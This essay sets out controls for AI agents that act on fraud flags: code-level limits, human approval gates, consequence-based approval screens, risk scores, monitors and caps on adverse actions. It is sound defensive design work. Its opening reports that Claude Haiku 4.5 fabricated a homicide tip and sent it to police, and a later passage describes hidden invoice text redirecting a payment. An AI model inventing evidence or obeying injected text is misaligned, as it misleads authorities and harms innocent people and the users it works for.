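In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up an eyewitness account of an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and submitted it to a real police force. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had directed the model to random websites and told it to complete tasks there, and that one site asked for information about the killing. According to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create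 accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive".

The model apparently treated the police form as one more task to finish. It had no evidence of a crime, so this was not whistleblowing. The instruction against destructive submissions relied on the model to classify a false tip as destructive, which it failed to do. A rule barring the test agent from submitting any form on a live website would have left less to its judgment.

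Police who receive a false tip are in the same position as a downstream agent that receives a bad flag, and a false tip that names a suspect could lead detectives to an innocent person. Anthropic found its model's false homicide tip in its logs only on September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it, and The News International's *Anthropic’s AI goes rogue, sends police a fake homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company then alerted the police. Bonifacic's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The police had not known about it because the email notifying them had gone to spam.

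## Design proposals for agents that act on flags

In many agent programs, a language model's output can trigger the next step without anyone reading it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced 917 model outputs in 40 popular open-source agent systems. Of these, 48% could choose the program's next operation or run as code, and 73% of that group, about a third of all the outputs, never reached a person.

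Most of these systems were coding tools or assistants, so the figures don't show how often agents freeze accounts or deny claims. The study also counted any output that could reach a decision, even if it rarely changed one. But its findings about safeguards are relevant to flags. Although 82% of the places had some check both before and after the model call, only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers derived for the task. One coding tool checked whether a model's reply contained Python code and ran the code without checking whether anyone had approved it. A bank's software could similarly check that "freeze account 4471" is a valid command without checking whether anything justifies the freeze.

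### Separating the output, the decision and the action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes separate controls for a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. For the salon owner, the output is "probable structuring", the decision is whether to freeze her account or do something milder, and the action is the command that restricts it. An agent allowed to read her transactions should not automatically be able to freeze them. Michigan's MiDAS lacked this separation, so a mismatch in the records could lead to a fraud finding and then to a seized tax refund without anyone making a new decision.

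The book offers a working vocabulary, not a tested design, but Weng and colleagues' study has some evidence on how to enforce the separation. They distinguish three kinds of limit:

- A limit in the prompt asks the model to behave, and fails whenever the model makes a mistake or hidden text persuades it otherwise.
- A limit in the code rejects forbidden actions, and fails only if the check has a bug.
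- A limit on capability withholds the tool, so the model cannot take the action at all.

Researchers found that 67% of the constraints developers had placed in prompts were only requests. They also identified 60 ways missing checks might lead to harm, and got 38 of them to work on running software. A small code change stopped all 38. These were security failures, and a code change can't determine whether a fraud flag is true. But it can block a freeze that no analyst has approved, whereas an instruction in the prompt may fail, as one did when Anthropic's model sent police a false tip.

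### Checks just before the action

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, shows how to mark a tool as needing approval. When the agent tries to use the tool, the program saves its progress and pauses until someone approves or rejects the action. The guide advises putting checks next to the tool that carries out the action, because some checks cover only part of a chain of agents. Input checks, for example, run only for the first agent. If one agent reads a bank's alerts and another freezes accounts, a check on the first agent's input will not catch a bad freeze.

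An agent that pauses for approval might resume three days later, so the software should check the flag's status again after the approval arrives. The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the request. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends "failing closed", which means blocking the action when a reviewer is unavailable. An agent waiting for permission to freeze an account should therefore leave it open. But if the agent is already holding a payment, blocking every further step would leave the customer waiting indefinitely, so the hold should expire without approval.

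Another kind of check traces each part of a proposed action to its source. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but hidden text in the invoice tells it to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but only the user can authorise the recipient. The researchers' software learns this distinction from past outcomes. It also compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as paying B or refusing, and chooses whichever it estimates to be better.

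In a test on unsafe tool calls, the software scored 7 points higher than its strongest rival on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of unsafe calls caught. On malicious add-ons, it led by 14 points. Yan and colleagues did not test it on fraud flags. It could stop a hidden message in a payment reference from freezing someone's account, but it would not detect an ordinary false positive, because all 9,990 of the bank's false flags come from a source the bank trusts. Comparing alternatives could help more if the agent had to consider whether delaying one payment would work as well as a freeze.

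### Approval based on consequences

A reviewer can also approve something harmful because the request shows only the next step. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies the raw invoices into "report.csv" and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The reviewer cannot see the problem because the recipient is allowed and the filename looks harmless.

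*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen that states what the action would do, given everything the agent has already done. The screen quotes the user's original rule and links each claim to the recorded events behind it. The researchers tested it with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

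| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

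Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A bank's agent could replace the request "Restrict account 4471?" with "This will block the customer's rent payment on Monday. The only evidence is four cash deposits." The experiment did not test whether such a warning protects strangers, because its unsafe requests broke rules the user had set.

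Reviewers may also stop reading requests closely, which is called *approval fatigue*. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only 10 in 1,000 were, and people judged them as they did with the best screen, they would reject about eight unsafe requests and 140 legitimate ones. Only about one rejection in 20 would prevent harm, and a reviewer might soon decide that it is easier to approve everything. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare. The problem can grow as an agent improves, because someone who has seen 99 good proposals has little reason to read the next one closely.

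The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, suggests that organisations using agents track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer, since few rejections and fast replies may be signs of rubber-stamping. But reviewers also rarely overrule an agent that is usually right. To tell the difference, a bank could mix 20 proposals it knows to be wrong in with the agent's real ones, disabling the freeze command for the test proposals. If a reviewer approves 15 of them, the low rejection rate is a sign of poor review.

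Fewer requests would also reduce fatigue. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor as an automatic block, without a human reviewer. In 120 runs with an attack, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6, while its completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the monitor had incomplete records, blocking every uncertain action cut completion to 77%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. For flags, software could refuse any freeze that lacks a reference number, and analysts could spend their time on cases where the evidence conflicts.

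### Risk scores and real-time monitoring

Some designs use a score to decide which actions need a person. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, give each tool a risk score based on its importance to the business. A task can take the highest score among the tools it needs, and a language model also estimates how uncertain it is about its plan. The task goes to a person if either number is too high:

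risk > 8 or uncertainty > 0.6.

In the paper's example, an agent that wants to isolate a hacked database has a risk score of 9.5 and an uncertainty score of 0.75, so a security analyst must approve its plan. An agent that counts sales leads has a risk score of 3 and an uncertainty score of 0.1, so it can proceed without approval. The paper reports no experiment.

The rule works poorly near its limits. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 goes ahead automatically, while one with a risk of 8.1 and an uncertainty of 0.01 needs approval. If the numbers were proportional to the harm of a mistake and its probability, the first task would have an expected harm almost 60 times as large. The cost rule avoids this because it multiplies the two.

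For fraud flags, both numbers could also measure the wrong thing. Freezing one customer's account hardly matters to a large bank, so a score based on business importance would be low even if she could not pay her rent. And a model can be certain that a freeze is the correct response to a fraud flag even when the flag has an 8.3% chance of being right. The bank would need to score the harm to the customer instead of the importance to the business, and use the flag's precision instead of the model's confidence.

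Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that track an agent as it works, and stop it or call in a person when something looks wrong. It recommends more monitoring when the stakes are high, actions are hard to reverse, and when the agent has more freedom, tools or memory. Different monitors would work before an action, during it and across several steps. At a bank, one might check a flag's status before a hold, another might detect that a hold on one payment has spread to the whole account, and a third might detect that the agent is holding payments from every customer of one branch.

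The report acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm staff or miss serious failures. A monitor also produces flags, so the bank needs to measure its precision too. The proposal draws on safety-critical industries and calls for more research on how to design and evaluate monitors for agents.

### What developers and Singapore ask for

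OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set three rules that bear directly on flags:

- Models should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and prefer options that disrupt other people as little as possible.
- Outputs from tools have no authority as instructions unless someone with authority has given it to them.
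- Models must not act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

Under the second rule, a flag reading "freeze this account" is only information. But a bank can give it authority by telling the agent to freeze every account the detector flags. The rule therefore protects customers more from commands the bank never authorized than from a bad bank policy. Similarly, an agent that drafts suspicious activity reports on the bank's instructions is not whistleblowing.

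OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version as organised around five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected, who would include the salon owner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

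Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding "actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI said the same of its models in 2025 and has since published tests that measure how well they follow its Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). A bank that relies on these documents alone has only the weakest of the three kinds of limit.

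Singapore's framework puts more of the responsibility on the organisation that uses the agent. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. If the approval system fails, the action should not go ahead. The framework also recommends access controls over instructions in a prompt. It suggests that agents send one another structured messages, which would make it harder to turn "possible gun, cancelled" into "gun".

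Two of its case studies show how companies divide work between agents and people. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not handle the other 10%. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos about where a client's wealth came from, and staff make the decisions.

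IMDA measures reversibility by how easily someone can undo a change to data or systems, though it warns that later obligations, such as a contract, can make this harder. This measure could mislead a bank, because an employee can unfreeze an account in a second but can't undo the effects of rent the customer missed during the freeze.

### One fraud flag from start to finish

The following procedure draws on these proposals and the earlier cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose the salon owner receives $2,000 from a stranger on a Friday afternoon and minutes later tries to send $2,000 to a new payee. Criminals move stolen money this way, so the bank's detector flags the payment. But the stranger is a customer who has paid in advance for a wedding party's hair, and the owner is buying a salon chair.

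1. The agent treats the flag as a claim. It writes "the detector suspects stolen money", so that nobody mistakes the suspicion for a finding.
2. It reads the flag's source, age, precision and status. This flag came from the bank's own detector ten minutes ago, is still active, and belongs to a type that is right 8.3% of the time. If the precision were unknown, the agent could place a short hold but nothing stronger.
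3. It takes the mildest holding action that would prevent the loss, which here means delaying this one payment for up to two days. The owner can use the rest of her account, and the agent has no tool for freezing it.
4. It looks for independent evidence. It asks the bank that sent the money whether its customer really made the payment, and asks the owner for her booking record and the invoice for the chair.
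5. If doubt remains, it escalates to an analyst who has the authority to release the payment. The request states what the delay will do to the owner, the evidence for and against her, and what is missing.
6. As soon as the delay begins, it tells her about it, the reason and how to object, as far as the law allows. If the bank files a suspicious activity report, the message must not reveal it.
7. It records the flag, the evidence, the decision, the action and who approved it, with the time of each.
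8. If the detector retracts the flag, the software releases the payment, refunds any charges and sends a correction to everyone the agent told.

This is affordable because the delay is short. If the delay costs an honest customer $20 a day, waiting two days and running a $30 check costs $67 on average, compared with $165 for releasing the payment immediately and $4,587 for freezing the account.

The sending bank's reply determines what happens next. The reply rates in this table are invented, but they show how the agent should use the answer.

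| Reply | How often if the money is stolen | How often if it is honest | Chance of theft after the reply | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer made the payment | 10% | 90% | 1% | Release |
| No answer in time | 30% | 9.9% | 21% | Analyst reviews the owner's documents |
| The customer did not make it | 60% | 0.1% | 98% | Analyst investigates |

If the chance of theft is 1%, the agent releases the payment, because a $30 check is worthwhile only from 1.5%. Even at 98%, the agent needs a further check before acting, since the threshold for acting without one is 99.4%. The analyst may also find that freezing the account would punish a victim, because a thief "overpaid" the owner with stolen money and asked her to send it on.

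Checking so many flags would be expensive. If all 10,890 flags were like this one, the replies would clear 9,081 payments and leave 1,809 for analysts to review, at a cost of about $54,000. The agent would also release 90 stolen payments, losing $180,000. The total of $234,000 is less than the $327,000 cost of having analysts check every flag, but it depends on the reply rates. If victims noticed thefts more slowly and 20% of stolen payments were reported as genuine, a payment reported as genuine would have a 2% chance of being stolen, and an analyst should review those payments too.

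Another objection is that a delay warns a real thief, who may empty the rest of the account before the analyst finishes. The agent could delay all transfers to new payees while letting wages, rent and card purchases through. This would let an honest customer keep buying food, although a thief could also spend some money by card.

Parts of the procedure have some experimental support. Weng and colleagues showed that limits in code can stop failures, and Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals among people who saw fuller information. Checking claims in a separate model call helped in tests on software code. None of those experiments involved a flagged customer, and the case for short holds, early notice and automatic reversal is based on failures at organizations such as Bank of America and HMRC. A bank could first run the procedure on closed cases without taking any action. It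 could then apply the procedure to a random half of new flags and compare the two halves on how long innocent customers waited for their money and how much fraud got through.

### A cap on adverse actions

An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. IMDA recommends rate limits on agents' use of tools, and Darapaneni and colleagues include a "budget and breaker" among the seven functions of their control system. An agent that acts on flags could have a cap on adverse actions per hour. A sudden rise in these actions may mean the upstream system has failed, perhaps after a bad software update, so the agent should stop and alert a person.

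Suppose the bank's agent normally delays four payments an hour and the cap is 12. If flags arrive independently, chance alone would push the number above 12 about once every five months of continuous operation. Now suppose a faulty update makes the detector flag 400 honest customers an hour for eight hours overnight. With the cap, the agent would delay 12 payments instead of 3,200 and alert the analyst on call, who could look for a common cause.

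A real wave of fraud would also hit the cap, and criminals might use up the cap deliberately by sending many small suspicious payments before a large one. The bank should keep the remaining flags in a queue, show the analyst the largest payments first, and allow short delays on very large payments under a separate cap. The bank also needs a limit for each batch, because flags can arrive all at once, as when Texas received 2,724 names from SAVE.

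A cap detects only sudden changes. MiDAS produced 22,427 fully automated fraud findings in about 22 months, or 1.4 an hour, and there may have been no spike because the system was unreliable from the start. An agency has to check a random sample of its decisions to find that kind of failure. If 93% of MiDAS's findings were already wrong in the first month, a sample of 50 would have contained about 46 mistakes.
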